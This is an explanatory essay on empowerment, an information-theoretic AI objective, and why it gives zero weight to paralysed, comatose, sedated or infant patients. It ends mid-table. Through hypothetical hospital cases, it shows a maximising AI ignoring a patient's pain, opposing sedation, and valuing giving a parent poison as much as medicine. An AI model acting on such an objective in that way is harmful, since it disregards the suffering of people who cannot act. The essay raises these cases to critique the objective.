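# Empowerment objectives and people who can barely act: capacity for action versus moral patienthood

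## What does empowerment measure, and why would anyone build an AI to maximise it?

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much a being's actions can change what it later perceives. It is high for a person who can reliably bring about many different outcomes and notice which one occurred, and zero for a person whose actions make no difference they can notice. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in 2005 as an all-purpose drive for artificial creatures. Since about 2014, some researchers have proposed AI systems that choose whichever actions leave the humans around them with the most empowerment.

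Infants, people in comas, people with severe paralysis and patients under sedation have little or no influence over what they later perceive, so they score near zero on empowerment, although hardly anyone thinks their interests count for less. How bad the mismatch is depends on the details of how empowerment is defined.

### From actions to bits

An agent, meaning anything that senses and acts, has actuators (whatever it acts with, such as legs, a voice or a mouse cursor) and sensors (whatever it perceives with). Its actions change the world, which changes its later sensor readings. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced empowerment by treating the path from actuators to later sensor readings as a communication channel, like a phone line. The agent's actions go in, sensor readings come out, and the world in between may garble the message. A channel's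 capacity is the most information it can reliably carry despite noise, and the paper defined an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actuators to its later sensor readings.

In notation close to that of a later overview by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, the formula is:

E(r) = max over p(a) of I(A; S | r)

- r is the state of the world at the start. Each situation gets its own score, so the same person can have high empowerment in a kitchen and low empowerment in a locked cupboard.
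- A is the sequence of actions the agent might take over the next n time steps, and a is one particular sequence. The number n is the horizon, the length of time over which effects count. In the basic version the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance; some later versions let it react along the way.
- S is the sensor reading at the end of the horizon.
- p(a) is a probability distribution over action sequences. Think of a lottery that picks what the agent does.
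- I(A; S | r) is the mutual information between actions and reading: the number of bits that the reading carries, on average, about which sequence the lottery picked.
- "max" means trying every possible lottery and keeping the highest value.

A convenient form for calculating by hand is I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A). H(S) is the entropy of the reading, or how uncertain an onlooker is about it beforehand, and equals −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s) over all possible readings s. H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the onlooker knows what the agent did. So more varied outcomes raise the score only to the extent that the agent's actions determine which one occurs.

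Suppose a person has eight buttons, and each one turns a lamp a different colour. The button determines the colour, so H(S|A) is zero. Pressing all eight equally often maximises H(S) at log₂ 8, so the person has 3 bits of empowerment. Salge and colleagues show that, when there is no noise, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable readings the agent can reach.

If four of the buttons instead turn the lamp red and the other four turn it blue, the person still has eight actions but only two outcomes to choose between, so the score falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues give the extreme case of an agent that has a hundred different actions but always perceives the same result, so its empowerment is zero.

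Noise is the third factor. If a two-way switch fails one time in ten, it leaves the lamp in the opposite state from the one chosen. The two positions are symmetrical, so the best lottery is fifty-fifty and H(S) is 1 bit. Knowing the position of the switch still leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp. The empowerment is therefore 1 − 0.47 ≈ 0.53 bits, so a 10% failure rate removes nearly half of it. At a 50% failure rate, empowerment is zero. At 100%, it is 1 bit again, because a switch that always does the opposite carries as much information as one that works.

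### The ceiling, the horizon and the sensor

An agent cannot send more information through the channel than its actions contain. With m actions available at each of T steps, there are m to the power T possible sequences, so empowerment cannot exceed T × log₂ m. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) states this bound for a version that lets the agent react as it goes. Actual scores are often far lower. In one of the 2005 experiments, an agent on an endless square grid could step in four directions or stay put. Over five steps the bound is 5 × log₂ 5, about 11.6 bits. But many routes end in the same place, so the agent can reach only 61 cells and its empowerment is log₂ 61, about 5.9 bits.

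Klyubin and colleagues then added a box that the agent could push. The score rose to as much as 7.8 bits next to the box, because some routes that had previously counted as the same now left the box in different positions. When they removed the box from the agent's sensor, the score went back to 5.9 bits everywhere, though the agent could still push the box.

Influence that never affects what the agent senses therefore does not count. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, their other paper of 2005, give the example of a neurosurgeon who may see that you can make a certain neuron fire. If you never perceive any result of this, directly or indirectly, it does not count as your control in their sense. Some later versions drop this requirement. In *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"), the formula of Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) ends the channel in the final state of the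 world instead of in a sensor, so a change can count even if the person never learns of it.

The horizon also limits what empowerment measures. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) explains that features of the world affect an agent's score only if its actions can reach them within n steps, so an effect that takes longer to arrive adds nothing. On an empty grid, a longer horizon adds little because the score grows only with the logarithm of n, but the score jumps when a movable object comes within reach.

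Empowerment rarely has an exact formula when the channel is noisy, so for small channels researchers usually compute it with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The algorithm starts with equal probabilities on all action sequences and measures how much each sequence's outcomes differ from the average. It then raises the probability of the sequences that differ most, rescales, and repeats until the average of these differences, which is the empowerment, stops changing. This takes too much computation for long horizons or large worlds, so researchers use substitutes. For their tests with real users, Du and colleagues measured how widely a sample of simulated end states spread out.

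### A score for situations, and no forecast of behaviour

The winning lottery is only a device for scoring the situation, not a prediction of what the agent will do. Klyubin and colleagues, in the 2008 paper, compare the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the body that is left, the "empty shell". The two 2005 papers are slightly less clear on this, since they also describe the winning lottery as the one an agent should follow to send itself the most information. Later work is clearer that the lottery is used only for scoring.

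Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, illustrate the difference with a cliff. An empowerment-maximising agent might like to stand where it could jump off, because the jump adds one more reachable outcome. It does not jump, because at the bottom it would have few options and a long climb back. Such an agent typically looks one step ahead, computes the empowerment of each state its actions might lead to, and takes the action with the highest average empowerment. The lottery is used only to compute these empowerment values, not to choose the agent's actions.

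The same separation holds when an AI maximises a human's empowerment. The lottery is then over the human's possible actions, and the AI's choices determine the human's situation. The formula doesn't include what the human does or would like to do. Someone who chooses to spend the afternoon on the sofa scores the same as they would if they were about to get up and repaint the house.

### From a creature's own drive to a goal for machines

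The original motive was biological. Natural selection gives an animal very sparse feedback, much of it in the form of death, so Klyubin and colleagues suggested in their 2005 papers that organisms might benefit from a general local signal that a situation is a good one to be in. Sugar is such a signal for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and they noticed that all three bring more options. They also had a precedent in Othello, where players improved a great deal once they learned to maximise "mobility", the number of moves open to them. Empowerment differs in counting only moves that lead to perceptibly different results. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, name related older ideas, including the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's maxim of always acting to increase the number of choices and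 Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, the damage that follows when nothing one does seems to have any effect.

For about a decade, researchers gave simulated agents no task except to keep their own empowerment high, rather than someone else's. Some learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, because an agent can reach more future states when the pole is upright than when it has fallen. In experiments from 2014, agents rearranged a world of blocks resembling Minecraft, and agents with different bodies left recognisably different structures behind.

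Klyubin and colleagues proposed that empowerment gives an agent a reason to stay alive without any special treatment of death. Once a predator has eaten the agent, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment drops to zero. The 2013 overview also treats the reverse as true, equating vanishing empowerment with the agent's death. That shorthand is harmless for a simulated cart with a pole on it, but much less so for a patient who is alive and cannot move.

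Salge and Polani trace the turn towards people to a 2014 workshop paper they wrote with Cornelius Glackin. Their 2017 article works out what a robot might do if it maximised a human partner's empowerment as well as its own. Du and colleagues followed with experiments on real users. Myers and colleagues scaled the approach up with machine learning in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a related method to language-model assistants. Under some assumptions, the assistant in the 2025 paper learns to write the text that the human would gain little empowerment from writing, roughly the predictable parts, and leaves the consequential choices to the human.

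### Helping without knowing what people want

An AI meant to give people what they want must first find out what that is. In one well-known approach, the assistance game, a human and a machine work towards the same goal, which only the human knows, and the machine infers it from what the human does. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this assumes a true utility function which the machine can identify, whereas human goals change and observation may never be enough to determine them. Inference can also fail because people behave in ways the machine's model of them does not predict, or because the real goal is missing from the machine's list of candidates.

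A machine that maximises a person's empowerment tries to make more outcomes reachable and leaves the choice to the person, so it doesn't need to infer their goal. Du and colleagues picture a robot that operates four doors for a person who wants to go through C. A robot that tries to infer the goal guesses B by mistake and opens that door. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A closed because it is too small for the person to fit through, and D closed because it leads to the same place as C.

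They also ran a simulation that shows the harm a wrong guess can do. A simulated walker stood in the middle of a grid, surrounded by four heavy blocks that only the assistant could move, and tried to reach a goal the assistant could not see. When the assistant chose between two candidate goals, one of them correct, the walker always reached the goal, in about 2.6 steps on average. The walker succeeded 55% of the time when the true goal was not among the candidates, and 50% of the time when every cell on the grid was a candidate. Typically, it failed because the assistant put a block on top of the real goal. The walker then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further clues, and the two stayed stuck for good. With an assistant that maximised empowerment, the walker succeeded every time but needed about 4.8 steps.

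I would not lean too hard on a small grid and a walker that always heads straight for its goal.

The starting position also mattered, since assistants that guessed from a faulty or overlong list still succeeded 90 to 92% of the time when the walker was boxed into a corner. With a short, correct list, guessing was as reliable as empowerment and faster. Still, the result supports the narrower claim that a machine can help someone without knowing their goal.

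A second attraction, according to Salge and Polani, is that a robot with this objective doesn't need to understand words such as "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. It also doesn't need to know what the person wants, but it does need a model of what the person can do and perceive, and of how the world responds to their actions.

Researchers have recognised for years that empowerment's indifference to goals is a drawback. Salge and colleagues warned in 2013 that a maximiser will not seek out the state somebody wants if that state is not a highly empowered one. Being asleep in a small dark room is one such state. Heitzig and Potham object that a capacity in bits has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, which they take to be a key part of what power means, so they propose a different measure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that either measure is a safe objective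 by itself.

### Words for who counts

In this work, "agent" is a technical term that covers bacteria and carts. Moral philosophers use it more narrowly. A moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake, whether or not it can act. A being has moral status when others owe it consideration for its own sake, not just because it is useful or somebody is fond of it. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain and relief.

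These definitions do not settle which beings each term covers. Most people would call a healthy adult both a moral agent and a moral patient, and a newborn only a moral patient. A thermostat wired to a heater is neither, but it counts as an agent in the 2005 sense because it has a sensor and an actuator, and it has perhaps one bit of empowerment.

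## What does the measure say about someone who can hardly act?

A conscious person who cannot move at all has zero empowerment, while a thermostat has perhaps one bit.

Suppose the probability of each possible sensor reading s is q(s) whatever the patient tries to do, so p(s|a) = q(s) for every action sequence a. Under any lottery over the patient's actions, an onlooker who does not know which action was picked expects reading s with probability Σ p(a) q(s), which equals q(s) because the p(a) add up to 1. An onlooker who knows the action also expects s with probability q(s). So H(S) = H(S|A), and the mutual information is zero. This holds for every lottery, so the maximum is also zero.

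Conversely, if two actions lead to different distributions of later perceptions, and the person chooses between them with equal probability, then what they perceive gives information about which action they chose, so empowerment is above zero. Empowerment is therefore zero exactly when nothing the person does affects what they later perceive.

The score can be 0 even when the patient's life is eventful. Suppose the next hour could go in eight equally likely ways, four of them painful, and the patient has no influence over which one happens. H(S) and H(S|A) are both 3 bits, so the score, H(S) − H(S|A), is 0. Pain relief that rules out the four painful hours lowers both terms to 2 bits, so the score is still 0.

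Zero is a correct measure of the person's control. The information theory library dit includes a zero-capacity channel among its examples under the name "useless channel". *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) describes empowerment as a measure of "possibility, not actual reward". *Active Inference* (2026) proposes empowerment as a metric of agency, using a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze as its example. Problems arise when an AI takes this measure as its objective.

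Such an AI compares the situations it could bring about and prefers those in which the person scores higher. A zero-capacity person is someone for whom no available action makes a distinguishable difference within the horizon. If that stays true in every situation the AI could bring about, the person scores zero whether the AI gives morphine or withholds it, turns them to prevent bedsores, or leaves the radio on at full volume all night.

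### Death and total paralysis score alike

Salge and Polani, like Klyubin and colleagues before them, consider it an advantage that empowerment needs no "external penalty" for death. They add that an agent can treat a falling score as a warning that it is heading for destruction.

The measure works for agents that lose their abilities on the way to death, but a fully conscious person with total paralysis has already lost them. This person's own actions can lead to only one outcome, so their score is log₂ 1 = 0, the same as after death. An AI that rated the patient's futures by the patient's empowerment alone would rate dying tonight the same as living another ten years.

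Guckelsberger and Salge (2016), in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, explicitly equate zero empowerment with death and say that the equation "holds in both ways". This alternative definition of death applies even if the agent's internal organisation is intact. Their example is a switched-off robot, which may have a full battery but can do nothing to regain control. They distinguish this from what they call information-theoretic death, a complete loss of organisation that no outside help can reverse.

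Guckelsberger and Salge base the link on the argument that an agent must act on the world to get the energy and materials it runs on. Once it cannot, its organisation will eventually decay unless somebody steps in. That is reasonable for a robot alone on a distant planet, but in a hospital, other people keep patients alive who can do nothing for themselves. Taken literally, the definition would also count every patient under general anaesthetic as dead during the operation. Guckelsberger and Salge were writing about artificial agents and did not apply the definition to patients. Salge and Polani say that their proposal is not a complete account of ethical robot behaviour.

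### A low score and a score that help cannot move

A maximiser would not necessarily neglect someone whose score is near zero. It acts on differences between situations, so whether it helps depends on how far its help could raise the score.

Salge and Polani simulated a person standing close to a laser that bars the way, and a robot that can block the beam with its own body. They mapped the person's empowerment for every position the robot might take. It was highest where the robot blocked the beam and low right next to the person, where the robot was in the way. Far from the person the map was flat, because the robot's position made no difference to what the person could do. The robot had reason to block the beam only while the person stood near enough to walk past it. If the person had no capacity to act, the map would be flat everywhere, even near the laser.

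The logarithm helps people who can do a little. Each doubling of someone's options adds one bit, so a single extra option adds 1 bit for someone who has one, 0.17 bits for someone who has eight, and about 0.0014 bits for someone who has a thousand. If extra options are equally hard to provide, an AI that maximizes the sum of everyone's bits will first help the people with the fewest options.

This priority is limited, because the AI still counts every bit the same. Taking a person's only bit and giving it to someone who already has ten leaves the total unchanged. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) lists protecting a person's "last" bit as a separate requirement, which takes an extra parameter to meet.

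The advantage also depends on reliability. Suppose a patient answers yes or no by tensing a muscle, and a detector reads the intended answer correctly half the time. This is no better than chance, so the score is zero. A better detector that is right 55% of the time raises the score to 0.007 bits. Improving another patient's rate from 90% to 95% adds 0.18 bits, about 25 times as much for the same five percentage points. Near chance, the score grows roughly with the square of the improvement, so the first improvements add almost nothing. An AI that judged each step by its immediate gain would see almost as little reason to help patients with the faintest signals as patients with none. To have a reason to start, it would need to foresee that the work could lead to a 99% detector, which scores 0.92 bits.

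### One hour in a hospital

Suppose a hospital AI adds up the bits of everyone in the building and has an hour to spend on one of three jobs.

| What the AI does | Options before | Options after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieves the pain of a conscious patient who cannot move at all | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Doubles what a surgeon can do | 8 | 16 | +1 bit |
| Gives a paralysed patient an eye-tracker with 32 choices | 1 | 32 | +5 bits |

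An assistant that maximizes empowerment sets up the eye-tracker in the first hour and would help the surgeon if it had a second. It has no reason to treat the pain in the third hour or any later one as long as some other job in the building would increase empowerment at all, because the calculation doesn't include how severe the pain is.

The 5 bits depend on the patient still being able to move their eyes. The patients in the first and third rows could look the same to a visitor and differ only in whether a few eye muscles work. Without an eye-tracker, each has only one option. If the AI bought one for each of them, the patient who can move their eyes would have 5 bits and the other would still have none.

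The 5-bit figure is also somewhat too high. Someone who can move their eyes can already choose what to look at, and the original definition counts that because a different view is a different sensor reading. If the patient can tell four views apart, they start at 2 bits and the device adds only 3. Misreadings also lower the figure. A tracker that picks a wrong item at random one time in ten gives about 4.0 bits instead of 5.

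The score does not depend on what the 32 items are, so long as each has a different result that the patient can perceive. A menu of 32 television channels would be worth 5 bits, and so would one with pain relief, a call button and thirty channels. Salge and Polani similarly argue that the score depends on whether a robot responds consistently to a person, not on which robot action follows which human action. They add that the person can learn a consistent pattern and use it to direct the robot. This helps someone who can only move their eyes, since a machine that responds reliably turns a tiny movement into a large effect. But the AI scores no higher for putting the items the patient needs most on the menu.

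A plain empowerment maximiser would also not stop at 32 items. Heitzig and Potham point out that it would offer as many options as possible, because the formula includes the noise in the device but not the person's own mistakes in choosing. Their alternative, individual power, scores how reliably a person could attain each of many possible goals. Like empowerment, it gives log₂ k bits for k goals that the person can attain for sure, but it falls when a long menu makes people choose badly. For a user who would hit the intended item on a 32-item screen about two times in five, their formula puts the best menu at around 19 items.

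### Pain counts through what it prevents

Pain lowers empowerment when it stops people from doing things. If a migraine leaves a surgeon with 4 options instead of 16, the surgeon's empowerment falls by 2 bits, and a tablet that cures the migraine restores them. For a person with zero capacity, neither the migraine nor the tablet changes the score. Because the score tracks lost ability rather than how bad the pain is, an AI maximizing empowerment would treat a mildly sore wrist that keeps a pianist from playing before it treated agony that a stoical clerk can work through.

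Side effects count in the same way. Suppose pain reduces a patient's empowerment by 1 bit, and the only drug that removes the pain causes drowsiness that reduces empowerment by 2 bits. The drug would lower the patient's empowerment by 1 bit overall, so the AI would advise against it. Some patients would agree, but the AI would give the same advice to those who would rather be drowsy than in pain.

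Salge and colleagues treat pain and empowerment as the same kind of thing. An animal that touches fire feels pain and pulls away, so pain stands in for a calculation about survival that the animal could not do. They introduce empowerment as another such stand-in, for being prepared. On that view, pain is an alternative signal to empowerment, so there is no reason for it to appear in the empowerment formula.

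Salge and Polani describe a game that shows how an agent of this kind treats injury. A computer-controlled companion, driven by a mix of its own empowerment and the player's, faced two enemies alongside the player. It got itself out of danger first, letting the player take a hit, and then removed the enemies. The player had health to spare, so the hit barely reduced what the player could do afterwards. Salge and Polani think the choice may well have been in the player's interest, because the player kept a companion and took only minor damage. That reasoning is fair for a game character, which feels nothing.

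Some evidence links empowerment scores to how people feel. Salge and Polani cite work by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith (2013) in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when it was high. This supports using empowerment as a rough guide to how someone feels during such a task. But it is weak evidence about someone whose score never changes, because a constant score cannot track changes in their feelings.

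### Sedation lowers the score

So far the AI has been indifferent to the patient's pain. Sedation puts it on the opposite side.

A patient who is suffering badly but can still do eight different things, such as calling a nurse or turning to the wall, has a score of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Deep sedation reduces the score to zero, so the AI counts it as a loss of 3 bits. If someone else has already started the sedative and the AI controls the pump, the AI counts turning the pump off as a gain of 3 bits.

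With a temporary sedative, the loss can be made up later. Suppose the AI adds up the patient's bits hour by hour. Four hours under anaesthetic reduce the total by 12 bit-hours. If the operation raises the patient from 8 options to 16, the patient gains 1 bit in each later hour and makes up the loss after 12 hours awake (longer if recovery is slow). An AI that looks only one step ahead, as the agents in many of the simulations do, would refuse the anaesthetic because the next situation scores 0 instead of 3. Salge and Polani acknowledge the general problem. They write that a robot of this kind might stop a bullet, but would need a vastly longer horizon to accept something unpleasant now for a benefit much later.

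With palliative sedation, by contrast, doctors keep a dying patient unconscious, often until death, because nothing else controls the suffering. If the patient has two days to live, sedation reduces empowerment by 3 bits for 48 hours, or 144 bit-hours, and no later hours remain to make up the loss. Extending the horizon to a year or a century does not change the total, since empowerment is zero after death with or without sedation.

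Palliative sedation can never raise the patient's own score, because empowerment cannot fall below zero and deep sedation reduces it to zero. This holds even though a patient in that much pain may not really have eight options. If the pain leaves only two, sedation lowers the score by 48 bit-hours instead of 144, and if it leaves none, sedation does not change the score. The AI would choose sedation only for the sake of something else, such as the nurses' time.

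### Who is at zero, and for how long

People in a coma choose no actions and perceive no results, and either one alone would put their score at zero. Their breathing affects the room, but they don't choose between alternatives, so the channel carries no information. The score stays at zero for as long as the coma lasts, and a treatment that would wake them counts only if the AI's horizon reaches that far. Heitzig and Potham mention that large applications will raise the problem of who counts as human. If the objective is a plain sum of people's scores, the answer makes no difference for someone who stays at zero in every situation, because adding zero doesn't change the total.

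A deeply sedated patient also scores zero, but for a known and usually short time. A lightly sedated patient, who still answers when a nurse speaks, scores somewhere between zero and their score when fully awake.

People with severe motor impairment can score almost anywhere on the scale, depending more on their equipment than on their diagnosis. Someone who can reliably choose once a second whether to press a switch can send ten yes-or-no signals in ten seconds. If a computer turns each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences into a different result, that person has up to 10 bits, while the surgeon in the example had 4 bits even after the AI's help. Without the computer, the switch user may have hardly any effect on the room. A maximiser looks most attractive for this group because small devices bring large gains.

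Salge and Polani note that when a robot has to learn how the world responds, its own ignorance lowers the score just as real noise does. If the AI has not learned to read a patient's meaningful twitches, that patient may therefore score the same as one whose twitches mean nothing. Only someone who is completely paralysed, including the eyes, is truly at zero, and a device that reads brain signals might change even that.

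Infants score slightly above zero. A newborn can cry, and the effect of crying depends on the adults nearby. If a parent comes nine times out of ten when the baby cries and one time in ten when it does not, the baby has about 0.53 bits of empowerment, the same as the faulty lamp switch. If the parent comes every time the baby cries, and at no other time, this rises to 1 bit. If the parent feeds the baby on a fixed timetable, the baby gets 0 bits from crying, even if it is well fed. An AI maximising the baby's score would make sure that crying gets a response, which most parents would approve of. It would have no reason to feed a baby that does not cry, unless it looked far enough ahead to count what the child will one day be able to do.

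The near-zero score also depends on which actions are listed, because the formula scores only the body and its surroundings. The score is tiny if the list contains only what a newborn can do on purpose, but a good deal higher if it contains everything a newborn's muscles could do under a skilled controller, though the baby is no better off. Heitzig and Potham object more generally that channel capacity corresponds to a fully rational actor. Assuming full rationality can also inflate adults' scores. Someone with advanced dementia and healthy limbs may score almost as high as a healthy person, since the doors still open and the stove still lights, and the formula doesn't measure whether they can still form a plan to cook a meal.

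## Would an empowering AI look after such people anyway?

The hospital AI in these examples only adds up bits. Most published proposals are less extreme, and most patients have relatives and nurses whose bits also count. So a patient might get good care even if their own score never changes.

### Three scores and a job

Salge and Polani wanted an objective that would do roughly the work of the Three Laws of Robotics, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rules that a robot must protect people, obey them and preserve itself. They give the robot three channel capacities to keep high:

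- The robot's own empowerment, from its actuators to its sensors, stands in for self-preservation.
- The human's empowerment, from the person's actuators to the person's sensors, stands in for protection. They expect it to keep the robot out of the person's way and to make it deal with threats that would kill or maim.
- Human-to-robot transfer empowerment, from the person's actuators to the robot's sensors, stands in for obedience. It rewards the robot for staying where the person can influence it and for reacting consistently to what the person does.

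The protection from injury comes from the human's empowerment score, so it covers only injuries that reduce what the person can do. A broken leg doesn't lower a completely paralysed person's score, so the robot has no reason to prevent it.

The transfer score does better for some patients because it depends on what the robot perceives rather than what the patient perceives. A patient who can tense one muscle on purpose but cannot tell what happens as a result has zero empowerment. A robot with a sensor on the muscle can still receive 1 bit from them, so it scores higher if it stays and keeps reading the muscle. However, the score doesn't make the robot use that bit to do what the patient wants. If the patient cannot tense the muscle either, the transfer score is also zero, and Salge and Polani write that then "not even this basic level of interaction is possible".

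The channel can also run the other way, from the robot's actuators to the person's sensors. In an earlier game, this version made a companion follow the player through narrow corridors that it would otherwise have avoided. This capacity is the only one of those discussed here that is above zero for a patient who feels but cannot act. A robot that can either stroke the patient's hand or leave it alone has 1 bit of influence over what the patient feels, so it would have a reason to stay at the bedside. But if it also learned two distinguishable ways to hurt the patient, its influence would rise to 2 bits. Salge and Polani prefer the human-to-robot direction, partly because the reverse can reward a robot for taking control away from the human.

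The robot's own empowerment also steers it away from people whose movements it cannot predict, since they add noise to its plans. The robot would therefore tend to avoid a patient with violent spasms.

Salge and Polani do not offer these scores as a complete account of ethical behaviour, and they treat safety and compliance as secondary to the robot's main mission. One use they suggest is to break ties between actions that do the job equally well. A nursing robot whose job is to relieve pain will then do so, and the three scores will only affect details such as which side of the bed it stands on. The mismatch does little harm in this case, but the patient gets pain relief only because someone made it the robot's job.

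### Who gets onto the list

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argues that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more health, knowledge, money and time, so an AI that increases people's power serves whatever they turn out to want.

This is good news for many patients, because the AI he has in mind is more capable than any doctor. If it could cure a paralysed person, it would have a strong reason to do so, since the logarithm gives more weight to gains for people who start with few options. It would also have a reason to keep the patient alive until the cure was ready. But it would have no reason to treat the patient's pain in the meantime unless the pain got in the way of the cure, and the argument doesn't apply to patients who will die before a cure arrives.

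Under the heading "Empower whom or what?", Cannell asks whether such an AI would work for all of humanity, or also for animals, aliens, dead people, fictional characters and the earth. He answers "maybe yes", depending on how broadly the AI recognises agents. He mentions an existing definition of agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. He then suggests a related definition of agents as systems that maintain power over the future, meaning that their actions have a high channel capacity to later states of the world.

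In Cannell's version, capacity determines both how much each person adds to the total and who is on the list of people counted. A plain sum ignores people whose capacity stays at zero whether or not they are listed, so being listed matters to them only if the designers add a safeguard, such as a guaranteed minimum for each person or a rule against harming anyone on the list. The patients who most need these safeguards would be left off the list and so unprotected. A company could easily qualify, because Cannell counts organisations as a form of agent and a large one can change a great deal.

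The test could also exclude people whose empowerment is only temporarily zero. A surgical patient who will have 3 bits after waking has none under anaesthetic. If the AI updated its list every minute according to present capacity, it would lose its reason to wake them. Cannell's wording stresses maintaining power over the future, so it probably includes this patient, but someone with permanent total paralysis would still fail the test.

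The definition he starts from is more inclusive. A conscious patient whose attempts to move do nothing would presumably try different things if a device made some of those attempts work, so they would count as an agent, though someone in a deep coma would not.

### Wanting not to suffer

In a comment on the essay, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes its inference from power to values. He distinguishes two ways in which fun, curiosity and the desire for status might be related to empowerment. People might be born wanting power and learn that status helps them get it. Or they might be born wanting status, because ancestors who wanted it tended to end up with more power and more descendants. Byrnes rejects the first account and accepts the second. He thinks these desires evolved because they led to power, but that people "want to have fun, and not suffer, etc., as an end in itself".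 An AI that maximised their empowerment would therefore pursue different things for them than they want for themselves.

His point applies especially to patients who cannot act, because pain still hurts them even though it may well have evolved to protect abilities they no longer have.

Cannell replied that he had not meant the first account either. He conceded that maximising long-term power can sacrifice short-term wellbeing, and suggested using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. He told another commenter that this is why the title says "almost". He also suggested matching the AI's discount rate (how much less it values later benefits) to a human's.

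The learned values would be a modest correction to a large empowerment term for a healthy adult, but they decide everything for a zero-capacity patient. That patient's empowerment term is zero whatever the AI does and whatever the discount rate. The AI also has to learn what the patient wants in the short term, and the usual evidence is behaviour. Empowerment was attractive because it avoided having to work out what people want, but Cannell's repair brings that problem back for the patients whose behaviour reveals least.

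The division between short and long term causes a further difficulty. Suppose the learned values cover the coming month and empowerment covers everything later. The AI would then give a permanently paralysed patient morphine today, and more when next month came. But it would have no reason, for this patient's sake, to start work on a better painkiller that would take two years to develop.

Byrnes also worries about how an AI would come to care about anyone's empowerment. He notes that a person distressed by someone else's helplessness can help them, stop thinking about them, or stop counting them among those who matter. He sees no clear way to ensure that a trained AI would help. If the AI recognised agents by their capacity to act, applying that definition would be enough for it to stop counting the helpless person.

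In the same discussion, a commenter asked what such an AI would do about someone who wanted to die. Cannell expected a purely empowering AI to oppose it, and argued that nearly all such people would choose to end their suffering without dying if they could. That seems plausible, but his argument depends on relief from suffering mattering for its own sake, which it doesn't under an objective that only measures empowerment in bits.

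### Protection through relatives and carers

A mother who can visit her paralysed daughter, play her music and watch her face relax has options that would disappear if the daughter died. An AI that maximises the mother's empowerment therefore has a reason to keep the daughter alive, even though the daughter's own empowerment score doesn't provide one. It also has a reason to let the mother into the ward and to explain the treatments she could choose between. The daughter benefits because her mother can affect her, much as animals in Kant's ethics benefit from duties that people owe to one another.

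To see how much this protects her, suppose a child is ill and will stay ill without medicine, and consider only what the parent can do about the illness.

| What the AI does | What the parent can bring about | Parent's bits | What happens to the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Illness only | 0 | Stays ill |
| Cures the child itself | Health only | 0 | Gets well |
| Gives the parent a medicine that always works | Health or illness | 1 | Depends on the parent |

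Curing the child gives the parent no more bits of empowerment than doing nothing, so the AI would instead give the parent the medicine, which scores 1 bit. That is often a good result, because nearly every parent would use the medicine and many would want to make the decision themselves. It is a bad result if the parent is asleep, abroad or cruel. The AI would gain the same 1 bit by giving the parent of a healthy child a poison, because the parent could then choose whether to make the child ill.

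Better care that does not depend on the parent can even lower the score. Suppose improved nursing lets half of all untreated children recover. The capacity then falls from 1 bit to about 0.32 (log₂ 1.25, by the formula for this kind of one-sided noise). The AI would count the better nursing as a loss because the parent's choice now makes less difference.

One reply is that a child's illness also limits what the parent can do. If the parent has 2 ways to spend the day while nursing the child and would have 8 if the child were healthy, a cure adds 2 bits, which is more than the medicine in the table adds. But the parent also gains 2 bits if strangers take over the nursing and the child stays ill. Caring for a dependant reduces the carer's options, so an AI that counts only options will treat the dependant as a burden.

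*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a milder example of this problem. Having a child limits where a family can go on holiday, but people don't want an assistant that stops them from having children. The same paper compares an empowering assistant to a good parent, who helps a child make decisions and flourish instead of prescribing an outcome. That comparison suits a ten-year-old, but parents of a newborn do prescribe outcomes, such as keeping the baby warm and fed.

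Patients with no relatives still get some protection, because nurses and doctors gain bits of empowerment from being able to act on them. But giving a nurse control over whether a patient is in pain adds 1 bit, the same as giving the nurse control over whether the corridor lights are on.

### What assistants trained on empowerment did

Du and colleagues describe a person who wants to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person or move the objects so that the person can walk. They note that either may be right in some contexts, and their method clears the path. That was enough for their trapped walker because it could walk. If it had been unable to, an open path would not have raised its empowerment score.

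Du and colleagues also tested an AI copilot for handicapped players of the video game Lunar Lander. The player fires three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, whose position changes from game to game. The copilot could override the player's inputs but could not see where the flags were. It got a reward for landing between them, and one version also got a small bonus meant to approximate empowerment. The simulated players were damaged copies of a trained pilot. Without the damage or a copilot, that pilot landed 58.2% of the time.

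| Simulated pilot's handicap | Landings alone | With ordinary copilot | With empowerment bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never does anything | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
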